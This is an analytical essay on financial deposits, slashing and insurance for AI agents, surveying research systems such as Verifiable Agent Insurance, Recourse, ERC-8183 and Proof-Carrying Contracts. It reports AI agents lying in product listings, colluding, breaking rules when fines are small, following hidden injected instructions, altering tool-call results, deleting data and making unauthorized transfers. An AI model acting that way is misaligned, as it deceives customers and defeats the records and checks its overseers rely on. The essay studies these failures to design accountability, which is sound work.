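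This argument is weaker against a rule about contradictory promises than against a rule about results, because the agent can still choose what to promise. It could sell the eleventh buyer a standby place, which the schema defines as a processor that becomes available only if another buyer doesn't arrive. It could also promise the laboratory an hour on Thursday without setting the exact time. The buyers would presumably pay less for these weaker promises.

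In an emergency, the agent could give the hospital access to the cluster without signing a promise of exclusive use. It would break its promise to the laboratory but keep its deposit, because it would not have signed a conflicting promise. A greedy agent could do the same for a higher bidder willing to go without a signed promise.

The laboratory would need another remedy in both cases. For valuable commitments, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends agreeing in advance on arbitrators, standards of evidence and cancellation periods, but acknowledges that disputes would proceed only at human speed. An arbitrator could excuse the agent that helped the hospital and penalize the one that took the higher bid, but the promise would then no longer be self-enforcing.

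## How large an agent's deposit must be and who loses it

A program that can recognize double sales deters them only if the agent's side stands to lose more than it gains. The required deposit depends on how much the agent can make by cheating, how likely the proof is to arrive in time, and who receives the confiscated money. The loss must also fall on someone who could have prevented the double sale, which is harder to arrange for an agent than for a validator.

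### The deposit for one hour

The deterrence condition given earlier sets the minimum deposit. If G is the gain from signing conflicting promises, D the deposit, and q the probability that proof arrives in time, equivocation doesn't pay when

qD ≥ G, or D ≥ G/q.

Suppose the cluster agent charges $100 for Thursday's hour. If it dishonestly sells that hour to 20 buyers instead of one, it collects $2,000, which is $1,900 more than it would have made honestly. If the proof arrives in time nine times out of ten, the deposit must be at least $1,900/0.9, or about $2,111, which is about 21 times the price of the hour.

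The agent's choices affect q, because more people can expose a larger fraud. Suppose each buyer independently has a 20% chance of reporting, and the proof needs reports from two of them.

| Buyers of the same hour | Gain from cheating | Chance that two or more report | Deposit needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $100 | 4% | $2,500 |
| 8 | $700 | 50% | $1,409 |
| 20 | $1,900 | 93% | $2,041 |

A deposit of $2,111 would deter the agent from selling to 8 or 20 buyers but not from selling to two, who would rarely both report. The deposit must be large enough to deter the fraud with the highest ratio of gain to risk. Qazi (2026), in *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols*, calls this the deterrence ratio. Qazi models networks in which independent providers supply services such as storage or wireless coverage and face regular audits. Honest providers sometimes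 fail audits too, so the risk in the ratio is only the extra chance of failing that comes from cheating. Providers stay honest if the stake they would lose plus the discounted value of their lost reputation is at least as large as the ratio.

An established agent that would lose $500 of future business could therefore post a deposit $500 smaller than a new agent with no such business to lose. The deposit must also be large enough to deter cheating when the gain is highest, not just on average. If a rush pushes the price to $500, selling the hour 20 times gains $9,500, and a deposit of $2,111 is far too small. Ethereum's stake failed to deter the 2023 relay attack for the same reason.

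Qazi also proves that no penalty can deter cheating that doesn't raise the chance of punishment. So if the rule only punishes contradictory promises, even a million-dollar deposit would not stop the agent from selling the hour once and leaving the cluster switched off.

A deposit held by a program has a clear advantage over an ordinary threat because it doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to punish. Someone who threatens a penalty may not want to carry it out when the time comes, as when a buyer decides that suing over $100 isn't worth the trouble. Traditional models of repeated dealings therefore have to show that punishing is in the punisher's interest. Qazi points out that code removes the doubt about whether the punisher will follow through, leaving only doubt about q.

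The deposit also costs money while it is locked. If the agent sells the hour about a month ahead and the deposit stays locked for 36 days, then at 5% a year the cost is

2,111 × 0.05 × 36/365 ≈ $10.

That is a tenth of the honest revenue if each sale needs its own deposit. The owner could reduce the cost by selling closer to the date or by using an asset that earns interest while locked. Buyers could also pay only after using the hour. The agent would then collect from at most one buyer, so it would gain almost nothing from a double sale, but it would have to trust the buyer to pay.

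### One deposit behind many promises

An agent could spread the cost of locking up a deposit by using one deposit for everything it sells. If the deposit backed 100 sales during the 36 days, the cost would be about ten cents per sale. But the agent could then sell many hours more than once before anyone noticed. If it sold each of ten hours to 20 buyers, it would gain $19,000 and lose at most $2,111.

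Each buyer could confirm that the deposit existed and was large enough to deter fraud over one hour, but could not see that the agent was using the same money to reassure 199 other people. Deterring all ten frauds would take a deposit of $21,111, which brings the cost back to about $10 per hour sold.

A public register like the one described in the previous section would solve this problem, because the program that holds the deposit could reserve part of it for each registered promise and refuse new promises once all of it was reserved. But if the register also showed which hour each promise covered, buyers could see that an hour was already sold, and no deposit would be needed to deter double sales. Deposits are therefore most useful when buyers want to keep their purchases private, but then buyers can't count how many others rely on the same deposit.

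A register could show only the number of open promises and the sum reserved for each. Buyers could then judge whether the deposit was large enough without learning what their competitors had bought.

### Paying the person who reports

Buyers are more likely to report a conflict if they receive part of the deposit. But if the whole deposit goes to whoever reports first, the agent can recover it by reporting itself through an accomplice, however large the deposit is. The accomplice can also copy a buyer's report and pay a higher fee to get the copy into the ledger first.

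Burning part of the deposit prevents this. If the program burns a share b and the accomplice recovers the rest, the condition becomes

qbD ≥ G.

| Share burned | Deposit needed | Left for reporters and buyers | Cost of locking it for 36 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2,111 | nothing | $10 |
| 50% | $4,222 | $2,111 | $21 |
| 10% | $21,111 | $19,000 | $104 |
| 0% | no deposit is enough | – | – |

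The burned part must be $2,111 in every case, so paying any reward or compensation requires a larger deposit. If only half the deposit is burned, the deposit must double to $4,222. With half of a $2,111 deposit burned, an agent with an accomplice would expect to gain $1,900 by cheating and lose $950.

A two-step report would stop the copying. The buyer would first register a fingerprint of the evidence and later reveal the evidence. The agent could still report itself immediately after the sale, but it would be certain to lose the burned half, so a deposit of $3,800 would be enough.

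The deposit can be smallest if the program burns all of it, but then 19 buyers get neither the hour nor their money back. The program could instead compensate victims, as STAKESURE would. If it burned half of a $4,222 deposit, the other half would refund all 20 buyers and pay $111 to the first reporter.

The agent can reduce these refunds by adding fake buyers. If it signs promises to 20 genuine buyers and 20 accomplices, and the program divides $2,111 equally among them, each genuine buyer gets about $53. Requiring proof of payment wouldn't help, because the accomplices can pay the agent and later pass their refunds back to it. The burned half still deters the fraud, so the deposit is more reliable as a deterrent than as compensation for buyers.

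### When a larger deposit makes honesty less attractive

A larger deposit gives a dishonest agent more to lose, but it also makes honest business more expensive. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can, in each period, either serve its customers honestly or take what it can and start again with a poor reputation. The agent's average rating and the length of its record determine how much business customers entrust to it.

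An honest agent earns a fee f on each dollar of business. A cheat takes a fraction θ of the business, but loses a stake equal to a fraction κ of the business and may also pay to re-enter the market. Locking up the stake costs an honest agent an amount a per dollar in each period. The agent values a dollar in the next period at β dollars today.

A good reputation brings more future fees, but it also puts more money within the agent's reach. When reputation changes slowly, the temptation to cheat grows with reputation if

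(θ − κ)(1 − β) − f + aκ > 0,

and shrinks with reputation if the left side is negative. Take θ = 0.7, f = 0.06, β = 0.9 and a = 0.03, which are among the values the researchers use. Without a stake, the left side is 0.01, so temptation grows with reputation. A stake above about 14% of the business reverses this. In the researchers' numerical solution, raising the stake further eventually left no reputation at which cheating was the better choice.

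A larger stake usually reduces an agent's temptation to cheat, but can increase it if the agent has a lot of business and the cost per period of locking up a dollar (a) is greater than 1 − β, where β is the agent's discount factor. If β is 0.95, this can happen when a is 7.5 cents, but not when it is 2.5 cents. A cheat loses the stake once, whereas an honest agent pays for the locked money in every period it stays in business. Those payments can outweigh the larger penalty if the agent is patient and its capital is expensive.

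Even so, Gatta and colleagues show that a larger stake never makes cheating more profitable than honesty at a reputation where honesty was more profitable before. It can increase the temptation to cheat, but only where honesty remains the better choice. This holds when reputation changes very slowly and the fee exceeds the cost of locking the stake. Otherwise, the researchers warn of "over-staking", in which a higher stake could make more agents cheat. The cluster agent would reach that point if the program burned only 10% of its deposit, because locking the deposit would cost $104 and the agent would earn $100.

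The model also assumes that every cheater loses its stake. If the proof arrives only nine times out of ten, the stake has to be larger to have the same effect.

In *Tempting the Agent*, honest agents put less effort into quality when the stake is larger, because the extra business that good ratings bring becomes less profitable. The paper therefore recommends the smallest stake that prevents cheating. In Qazi's model, the cost of capital affects whether providers join but not whether they cheat, because every provider locks the same amount regardless of its behaviour or reputation. A cluster agent with a fixed deposit fits Qazi's model better, while one whose deposit grows with its sales is closer to *Tempting the Agent*.

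### Agents that weigh the loss

An agent's deposit often belongs to its principal or to the company that provides the agent. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), for example, the provider funds a reserve before customers start using the agent. The threat of losing the deposit affects the agent's choices only if the agent takes into account the losses of whoever owns it.

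*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) reports that a Qwen model broke 13.3% of its 143 explicit promises in a game played for tokens. The closest test of whether a deposit changes such behaviour is *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), in which copies of GPT-4o traded with one another. A seller made $4 by honestly selling a high-quality product and $6 by passing off a low-quality one as high-quality. In one version of the market, sellers could back a listing with an $8 deposit. A cheated buyer could pay $1 to challenge the sale and receive the deposit.

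A seller who cheated on a product with a deposit gained $2 more than by being honest but risked losing $8, so cheating became unprofitable once buyers challenged more than a quarter of such sales. When deposits were available, average counterfeit sales fell from 45.8 to 14.0. Deposits were optional, so some of the remaining counterfeits may have been sold without one. The researchers ran each version only five times, and the results varied widely. When they told sellers that a price war was under way, deposits made little difference, and counterfeit sales averaged 8.0 with deposits and 9.8 without.

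Fines had a similar effect on collusion. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) put pairs of firms run by language models in a simulated market, where they tended to divide the products between them instead of competing. The researchers designed penalties using the inequality above, with the expected sanction at least equal to the gain from collusion. Severe collusion fell from 50% of runs to 5.6%. A written ban without penalties made no reliable difference. The firms also received warnings, possible suspensions, and credits for good behaviour, so the fines may not account for the whole reduction.

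A penalty that is too small can be worse than none. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve models on a rule that required them to buy from certified suppliers, who charged at least $2,100 more than the others. Gemini 3 Flash always obeyed when the prompt didn't mention a penalty, but only 34% of the time when the prompt said that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. With a likely audit and a $7,200 fine, it always obeyed again. Five of the models obeyed every time even with the small fine, so this reaction is common but not universal.

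Gemini's behaviour fits the inequality closely, since the small fine made breaking the rule cheaper than obeying it. Similarly, a cluster agent that would never have considered selling the same hour twice might start to treat a deposit that is too small as the price of doing so.

Other models respond to a penalty only after incurring it. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, studied four models that wrote product listings and often invented features. Customer complaints lowered a merchant's rating and sales, but this alone barely changed how much the models lied. They improved when a falling rating prompted the software to send them a short note asking them to reconsider what might have reduced their sales. When the note stayed in memory, the rate of invented features fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two models that lied most, and by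 17 and 34 points in the others. When every prompt explained the penalty, about half of the added features were still false.

A merchant's ratings can fall gradually, which gives the merchant a chance to learn, but an agent that learned only from losses would have to lose its deposit first.

The position of a sentence in a prompt can also change how much weight an agent gives to costs. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026) reports that moving one sentence about fees to the first paragraph of the prompt raised the rate at which agents trading real money cited fees to 74%, with the same model, wording and market. An owner could therefore make an agent more or less careful with its deposit without changing the amount.

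Penalties imposed by other agents look less promising. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) tested language models in a game where players can pay to punish those who contribute too little to a common fund. Punishment often makes people contribute more, but it did not increase contributions among models of any size tested, and some models punished the most generous players. Slashing avoids this last problem because the agents don't choose whom to punish.

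In most of these experiments, the researchers gave the agent a profit to pursue or a budget to protect. An agent with a different goal may not care about its principal's deposit. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests deposits of computing time or model credits, which an agent may need for its own work. *How to Count AIs* proposes companies that humans own but AI agents run. Such a company would hold its own money and computing power, so losing a deposit would leave its agents with fewer resources to pursue their goals. The proposal depends on those agents having stable goals and planning far enough ahead to protect their resources.

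### Agents that err or get hijacked

An agent that sells an hour twice by mistake hasn't compared the gain with the penalty, so a larger deposit won't make it more careful. Mistakes are common enough to matter. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) tested eight models on economic tasks with rules, and the models broke them in 8.5% to 40.6% of cases.

The deposit can still influence the owner, even if the risk of losing it doesn't change the model's behavior. If an agent accidentally double-books one in every 100 hours it sells and every conflict is detected, a $2,111 deposit costs the owner an average of $21 per hour sold. If the signing software described in the previous section reduces the rate to one in 10,000, the average falls to $0.21, so the owner has a reason to install it if it costs less than about $20 per hour sold.

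Hijacking is harder to deter because the agent's owner, not the attacker, would lose the deposit. An attacker might hide instructions in a message that the agent reads and get it to sign conflicting promises. A competitor might do this just to hurt the owner.

Compensating buyers can make it profitable to trick an agent into selling the same thing twice. Suppose the program burns half of a $4,222 deposit and divides the rest between the buyers. An attacker could pose as two buyers, trick the agent into selling both the same hour for $100 each, and collect $2,111. If the program instead refunded only the price each buyer had paid and gave the reporter $111, an attacker who also reported the conflict would get back the $200 and make $111. Owners therefore have a reason to prefer small refunds, even if a victim's losses are larger.

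### Principals that cheat

The deterrence inequality works best when the principal decides whether to cheat, because the same party then gains from cheating and loses the deposit. The deposit also helps deter people whom lawyers call judgment-proof, meaning they can't pay the damages a court might award. Someone with $500 can't pay more than that whether the court awards $1,900 or $19,000, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter them.

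A principal puts up a deposit before any wrong occurs. A principal with $500 could not put up $2,111 and so could not make the promises. This protects buyers but also shuts out honest principals with little capital.

According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), the amount an AI provider pledges in case its work fails should be large enough to compensate the client, but no larger than the provider can pay or courts will enforce. A locked deposit removes doubts about the provider's ability to pay, but the legal limit could still matter because the cluster agent's deposit is 21 times the price of the hour. An owner who lost it could ask a court to order the buyers to return whatever they received beyond their losses.

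*How to Count AIs* lists other reasons holding principals liable may fail, including that they may live abroad, be dead, or be hard to find. A deposit works in all these cases because nobody has to find the owner to collect it. To recover losses larger than the deposit, however, the buyers still need an owner they can identify and sue.

### Many agents built on one model

Separate owners may run agents built on the same model, so one faulty update could make many of them double-book at once. Suppose 1,000 owners each post $2,111 and an update causes 200 agents to sell the same hour twice. Ethereum's correlation penalty takes a percentage of each slashed deposit equal to three times the share of all deposits that were slashed. Here that share is 20%, so each of the 200 agents would lose 60% of its deposit, or about $1,267. An agent that cheated alone would lose 0.3%, or about $6.

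This formula would let a lone cheat keep almost all of a $1,900 gain and charge 200 owners heavily for somebody else's mistake.

A correlation penalty could instead be a surcharge on top of a full basic penalty. This could be justified because simultaneous failures can do more harm than the same number of separate ones. If 200 clusters are overbooked in the same week, a laboratory that loses its hour may be unable to find another. A surcharge would also encourage owners to use different models, much as Ethereum's penalty encourages operators to use different software.

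But choosing a different model may not help much. Okamoto and colleagues tested purchasing agents built on twelve models from eleven developers. When an employee told the agents that a deadline was close, and the rule was neutrally worded with a small fine, every model obeyed it in 9% of cases or fewer. With a strict instruction to follow the law whatever the user said, one model obeyed in 100% of cases, while the others ranged from 0% to 45%. These agents were breaking a purchasing rule, not signing contradictory promises, and separate signing software could have blocked a double sale whichever model was under pressure. Even so, an owner who had carefully chosen an unusual model might still have paid the surcharge.

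Shared models can also weaken detection. If the buyers' agents share a fault that stops them from reporting conflicts, q falls for every seller at once. A drop from 0.9 to 0.5 would raise the deposit needed for one hour from $2,111 to $3,800, and owners would have no warning that their deposits had become too small.

A shared reserve can similarly run out when many agents fail at once. If one provider backed all 200 agents with a single $2,111 reserve and 200 buyers were each owed $100, it could refund only 21 of them. Refunding all 200 would take $20,000, though $2,111 would easily cover an isolated mistake.

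It would be fairer for the developer or provider that released the faulty update to pay the surcharge. An owner can install signing software and keep a proper calendar, but usually can't inspect the model or know how many competitors use it. The developer can test an update before 200 owners depend on it, so requiring a deposit from the developer would put the loss on the party that could prevent the failure.

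## Bonded-agent systems built so far

Several teams have designed systems that back an AI agent's conduct with money, ranging from forum proposals to software running on a public blockchain. These systems mostly penalize broken rules or bad work, and in most of them someone must judge the evidence before any money is transferred. None of them takes an agent's deposit for signing two conflicting promises.

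### A reserve behind a promise

Verifiable Agent Insurance (VAI), from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, is the most complete of these systems. A customer harmed by an agent currently depends largely on the goodwill of the agent's provider. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms cap liability at twelve months of fees, with exceptions, and that the provider may hold the logs a customer needs to support a claim. Under VAI, the provider states in advance exactly what would cost it money.

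Take an email assistant that may write only to people on a list. Its provider registers a promise with four parts:

- a predicate, which is a short program that reads a record of the agent's actions and reports whether they broke the rule;
- parameters, in this case the name of the email tool and the list of permitted recipients;
- a payout for a customer who proves a violation, say 0.1 ETH;
- a reserve that funds all the payouts, say 1 ETH.

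A smart contract stores the payout and fingerprints of the predicate and parameters, so the provider can't add a recipient later without detection. The researchers wrote five predicates, which cover destructive actions without permission, actions outside a set scope, payments to unapproved merchants or above a cap, data sent to unapproved recipients, and actions that exceed a limit on number or amount.

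An agent acts by calling tools such as "send email" or "write file", and the software around the model passes these calls through a shared point. There, VAI's recorder saves each tool's name, inputs and reported result, along with any permission the user gave. After each entry, it signs a checkpoint and sends it to the customer. The checkpoint contains the number of entries so far and a fingerprint of them all, so any later change to them is detectable. By default, the recorder also puts a fingerprint on the ledger after every ten entries or 30 seconds, which protects customers who don't keep their checkpoints.

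A provider could still run a tool without recording the call. To prevent this, the recorder signs a description of each call and runs the call only after the customer's software has checked and stored that description.

A customer who finds a violation can then claim the payout:

1. The customer files a challenge with a bond and, if possible, the latest signed checkpoint. The smart contract sets the payout aside.
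2. The provider has three days to send the full record and the parameters to a verifier.
3. The verifier compares the record with the fingerprints on the ledger and with the customer's checkpoint, then runs the predicate.
4. If the predicate finds a violation, the customer receives the payout and gets the bond back. Otherwise the payout returns to the reserve and the provider keeps the bond.

The provider also loses if it misses the deadline or sends a record that doesn't match the fingerprints, so hiding the evidence carries the same penalty as the violation. If the verifier never rules, the customer can withdraw the challenge and recover the bond after ten days. Customers must file within 30 days of the session's final entry on the ledger. A laboratory that booked the cluster two months ahead and discovered the double sale on the day it was due to use it would miss that deadline.

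### What the predicates catch

The researchers ran VAI on records from three benchmarks. In AgentDojo, agents read material that contains hidden malicious instructions. In τ³-bench, they serve airline and shop customers under a written policy, and in ClawsBench, they do office tasks in simulated workplace services. The table counts a violating run as detected if VAI found at least one violation in it.

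| Benchmark | Runs with a violation | Detected from original records | Detected from structured records |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 427 | 93% | not retested |
| τ³-bench | 274 | 18% | 60% |
| ClawsBench | 8 | 38% | 38% |
| All | 709 | 63.6% | 79.8% |

The overall figures depend heavily on AgentDojo, which supplies 60% of the violating runs and keeps its original result in the second total. An agent that sends money or data to an attacker leaves the attacker's address in the recipient field, where a program can easily find it. Customer-service agents often broke rules about consent, which the original τ³-bench records contained only as chat text. After the researchers added a tool through which the agent asks the customer to approve an exact action and records the answer, detection on that benchmark more than tripled. Most of the remaining misses involved a rule about whether the agent's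 statements to the customer came from the customer or from the agent's tools. A program can't check this without interpreting language.

VAI also reported violations in 20 of 298 runs that had none, or 6.7%. With structured records the figure was 22, or 7.4%. In one false alarm, a user asked the agent to email hotel details to the user's wife and gave her address. The address wasn't on the structured list, so the predicate reported a violation. The provider would then have to pay, even though the agent did what the user asked. At a rate of 6.7%, a reserve worth ten payouts would last about 150 sessions without violations if every customer with a false alarm filed a claim.

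These rates depend on how well the researchers identified the real violations. For τ³-bench and ClawsBench, three language models labelled each run and the majority decided. Their labels matched those of two human annotators on 27 of 30 sampled τ³-bench runs and 24 of 30 ClawsBench runs. But the models found only one of the five violations that the humans found in the ClawsBench sample, so the ClawsBench results are weak evidence.

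### Sixteen challenges and an honest recorder

The researchers also tested the whole process on the main network of Base, a blockchain that settles its transactions on Ethereum. They filed 16 challenges against 13 sessions of Hermes, an open-source agent, and every challenge ended as the design intended. In two of them, the agent had written a file outside its permitted folder, and the provider had deleted the entry before putting any fingerprint on the ledger. Of these two challenges, only the one backed by a signed checkpoint succeeded, so a customer who doesn't keep checkpoints can lose a valid claim.

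Running VAI takes less than 80 milliseconds per tool call and costs less than a cent per session. The test payouts were only 0.00000001 ETH, and filing a challenge cost about 184 times that in fees. The tests are good evidence that the software settles claims correctly, but they don't measure whether a reserve makes providers more careful.

VAI requires customers to trust the provider to install the recorder unmodified wherever the agent uses a tool, and the verifier to rule honestly and on time. The researchers suggest replacing the verifier with a zero-knowledge proof, which would let the provider prove, without revealing the record, that it ran the checks correctly. The recorder is harder to replace, because if a provider routes a call around it, there is no record to check.

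The agent must also be unable to tamper with the recorder or the results it receives. The VAI paper itself cites an investigation that gives reason to doubt this. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, investigated a 2026 break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It found that agents had altered what their tool calls returned in about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed. A recorder that saved such results would preserve false evidence.

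The reserve also has the self-reporting weakness described in the previous section, because the smart contract burns none of it. A provider can pose as a customer, make its own agent break the promise, and collect the reserve before real customers file claims. It can't take money already set aside for an earlier claim. The researchers expect damage to the provider's reputation to limit this to one use, since anyone can see the empty reserve, but that does little to deter a provider that can return under another name.

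### Damage, insurers and panels

Other designs leave more to judgment than VAI does. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a system that pays for the damage an agent causes. In *Insured Agents* (Hu and Chen, 2025), an insurer puts up the stake. In *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026), a panel of people orders the slashing.

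| Design | What triggers the loss | Who decides | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAI | a broken rule, or a missing or altered record | a verifier that runs a predicate | benchmarks and tiny sums on Base |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | damage that remains after an attempted repair | nobody if the claim goes unchallenged, otherwise an oracle or arbitrators | simulations, local copies of services and a test network |
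| Hu and Chen | harm to a user | the insurer, then a verifier | a proof in a simple model |
| Ruan and Zhang | misconduct that software or people have flagged | a human panel | a planned experiment |

Bindschaedler and colleagues call their system Recourse. If an agent deletes too many rows from a database, the software first tries to restore them from a saved copy, and the bond pays only for what it can't restore. In the researchers' example, the operator posts a $10,000 bond, and the payout, capped at $1,000, depends on the number of rows lost and the length of the outage.

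A claim based on good evidence succeeds unless somebody challenges it within a set period. The claimant and the challenger each post a bond *b*, and the loser's bond goes to the winner. If checking the claim costs *c*, a watcher who thinks it is false with probability *p* profits from a challenge only when

*p* > 1/2 + *c*/(2*b*).

With a $100 bond and a $20 checking cost, a watcher must be more than 60% sure of winning a challenge to expect a profit. Small claims may therefore attract no watchers. In a simulation with inflated claims and nobody to challenge them, uncompensated losses were about five times as high as normal.

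In simulation, Recourse cut uncompensated harm by about half compared with a system that only authorized actions and tried to undo the bad ones. A company that held the deposit itself and used the same payout rule did equally well. The blockchain's advantage is that the operator can't refuse to pay, but the simulation didn't test this because the simulated company never refused.

Recourse pays automatically only if the service provider has signed the evidence or anyone can reproduce it. In the tests on local copies of real services, the operator signed all the evidence, and the design sends such evidence to arbitration. Automatic payment based on a real service provider's evidence remains untested.

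In Hu and Chen's design, the agent pays a premium to an insurer, which gets private access to its logs. The insurer's stake compensates users if a verifier upholds a claim. Hu and Chen prefer this to a single slashing rule because agents' tasks are varied, often private and sometimes a matter of taste, so misconduct is harder to prove than in a blockchain protocol. Their proof assumes that the verifier never makes a mistake. It shows that an agent has reason to stay honest if

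deductible + value of future business > gain from misbehaving.

The deductible is money the agent posts with the insurer. The insurer's stake doesn't appear in this condition because the agent doesn't lose it. If the cluster agent could gain $1,900 by selling one hour to 20 buyers, a $2,000 stake from an insurer could refund all of them, but the agent would still need to have more than $1,900 at risk in its own money and future business. Insurance can therefore replace a deposit as compensation for buyers, but not as a deterrent to the agent. An insurer could strengthen deterrence by refusing to cover an agent that has caused a loss.

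AgentCity is a proposed economy in which agents with different owners vote on how to divide up joint projects. Software flags suspicious work and groups of agents that vote too similarly, and a panel of at least five people can order a penalty against an agent's human owner. Panel members post stakes too, and two thirds of them can slash a colleague's stake. Ruan and Zhang planned experiments with up to 1,000 agents, using fixed decision rules in place of the panel. They report only pilot runs with five agents and mock contracts, so there is no evidence yet about how the slashing affects behaviour.

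### Ethereum's standards for agents

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) is one of Ethereum's shared standards, which let separately written programs work together. It describes three registries for agents, which cover identities, reputation and the results of outside checks. Developers can choose how those checks work. One option is stake-secured re-execution, in which someone with money at risk repeats the agent's work. The standard leaves each application's logic to other software.

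According to RNWY, a website that rates registered agents, ERC-8004 has been live on Ethereum's main network since January 29, 2026, and more than 150,000 agents have registered. Registration shows that an agent has an identity but doesn't show whether it has posted a deposit.

EigenLayer could supply the stake for such checks. In the forum discussion of *ERC-8004*, one participant brought up validators that are "AVSs", EigenLayer's term for services backed by its stakers, but thought the trust model needed more work. The VAI researchers suggest that reusing staked ETH this way could make reserves cheaper. Neither proposal defines an offence for which an agent would lose the stake.

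*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) specifies how to pay an agent for a single job. The client locks up the payment, the agent submits its work, and an evaluator decides whether the job is complete. If the evaluator rejects the work or the job expires, the client gets the money back. The agent loses its fee but no deposit, because the locked money belongs to the client. CryptoSlate describes the standard as a draft, though developers have begun building on it. One developer in the discussion of *ERC-8183* reports running an evaluator on Base's main network. In a test, three language models judged a piece of work, and the evaluator rejected it because one objected, though the other two approved.

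A client can also act as its own evaluator, reject good work and take the money back. A participant in the *ERC-8183* discussion points out that the agent then has no recourse.

Other developers want to add deposits. In the *ERC-8183* thread, its designers describe ERC-8210, a proposed companion standard that would set aside part of an agent's collateral for each job and block new jobs once none was left. This would stop an agent from using one deposit to reassure many clients, but a "claims resolver" would still have to decide who gets paid. Demsys, another developer in the thread, has built a test system that slashes evaluators for wrong verdicts. It started with two evaluators, both run by Demsys. AgentBond, described by its developer in the same thread, would back agents with bonds and let two of three reviewers settle a dispute. It too runs on a test network.

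AgentChain comes closest to slashing without a judge. Its developers say in the *ERC-8004* thread that it already runs on Base. A worker locks up a bond and returns the result of a computation, which any watcher can dispute. Each round of a dispute narrows the disagreement roughly eightfold until one step remains, which takes 11 rounds for a computation of four billion steps. A proof of that step settles the dispute, and the winner collects both bonds. AgentChain penalizes wrong answers, so the method works only for computations that others can repeat exactly.

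### The nearest thing to equivocation

VAI comes closest to penalizing equivocation. The checkpoint sent to the customer and the final fingerprint on the ledger both describe the same session. If no single record fits both, the provider loses the payout, even if the agent broke no other rule. But this penalizes a provider for conflicting accounts of what its agent did, rather than an agent for conflicting promises. Finding the conflict also requires a verifier with access to the underlying record, because VAI calculates the two fingerprints differently.

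VAI would not catch the double sale of the cluster hour by comparing the two promises, because each predicate is applied to the record of only one session. The laboratory's session and the film studio's session each contain one sale that looks proper on its own. The provider could instead promise that the agent will check its calendar before every sale and never sell an hour that is already taken. The studio's session would then contain both the calendar entry and the forbidden sale. An owner who kept a separate calendar for each buyer would still escape the penalty.

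Builders may have neglected equivocation because customers have had more urgent complaints. None of the nine reported incidents that the VAI researchers examined involved conflicting promises. The incidents included a deleted company database, a purged inbox and an agent that mined cryptocurrency without permission.

### Stopping the action beforehand

Ciliberto and colleagues' Proof-Carrying Contracts are meant to make breaches impossible by requiring an agent to prove that each action respects its contract. The agent runs inside a sealed environment called the Airlock, which checks the proofs, and it can affect the outside world only through the tools its contract provides. Each proof must hold no matter what the tool returns.

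In Ciliberto and colleagues' travel example, the Airlock also holds the family's passport, which the contract allows it to send only to the consulate. An attacker emails the agent instructions to send the passport to another address, and the agent tries to obey. The agent can't prove that sending it there complies with the contract, so the Airlock doesn't release the passport. This protection doesn't depend on detecting the attack or the agent's intent.

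Prevention is better than a penalty when money can't repair the harm. A payout doesn't make a leaked passport secret again, and Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude leaks and irreversible transfers from Recourse for a similar reason. Prevention is also better when the possible loss is far larger than any practical deposit. In one VAI case study, an agent called Lobstar Wilde sent tokens worth about $450,000 to a stranger who had asked for about $320. A payout of 0.1 ETH would have covered almost none of that loss, while a payment cap enforced in advance would have stopped the transfer.

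Unlike a deposit, the Airlock also works on agents that make mistakes or get hijacked. It doesn't require anyone to discover the breach, find a second victim or submit evidence before a deadline.

For the cluster, the Airlock could hold the agent's signing key and enforce a clause against selling any hour to two buyers. The agent could then sign the laboratory's promise but not the studio's. The signing software described earlier would do the same, but the buyers would have to trust the owner to run it. Before signing a Proof-Carrying Contract, the parties can confirm that the Airlock is genuine through remote attestation, a hardware-backed check of which program is running.

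The Airlock can block a bad action but can't guarantee a good result. If the power fails on Thursday, the laboratory won't get its hour, whatever was proved earlier. The travel contract can't guarantee the trip either, but it returns the €300 the family set aside for the travel agency if the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass.

The guarantee also depends on accurate descriptions of the tools. If the booking tool reports a confirmed room that the hotel never reserved, the Airlock's records will show the contract as satisfied even though the family has no room. The clauses may also fail to express what the parties wanted. Because the agent must find a proof for every request, it may have to give up a harmless action that it can't prove safe.

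Ciliberto and colleagues have formalized the system in the proof assistant Lean and published the code, but their paper covers one agent under one contract. If the cluster's owner ran two Airlocks with separate calendars, each could approve a sale of the same hour. The owner could also keep a copy of the signing key and sell the hour without using an Airlock. A deposit would still protect the buyers if both promises were signed with the same key.
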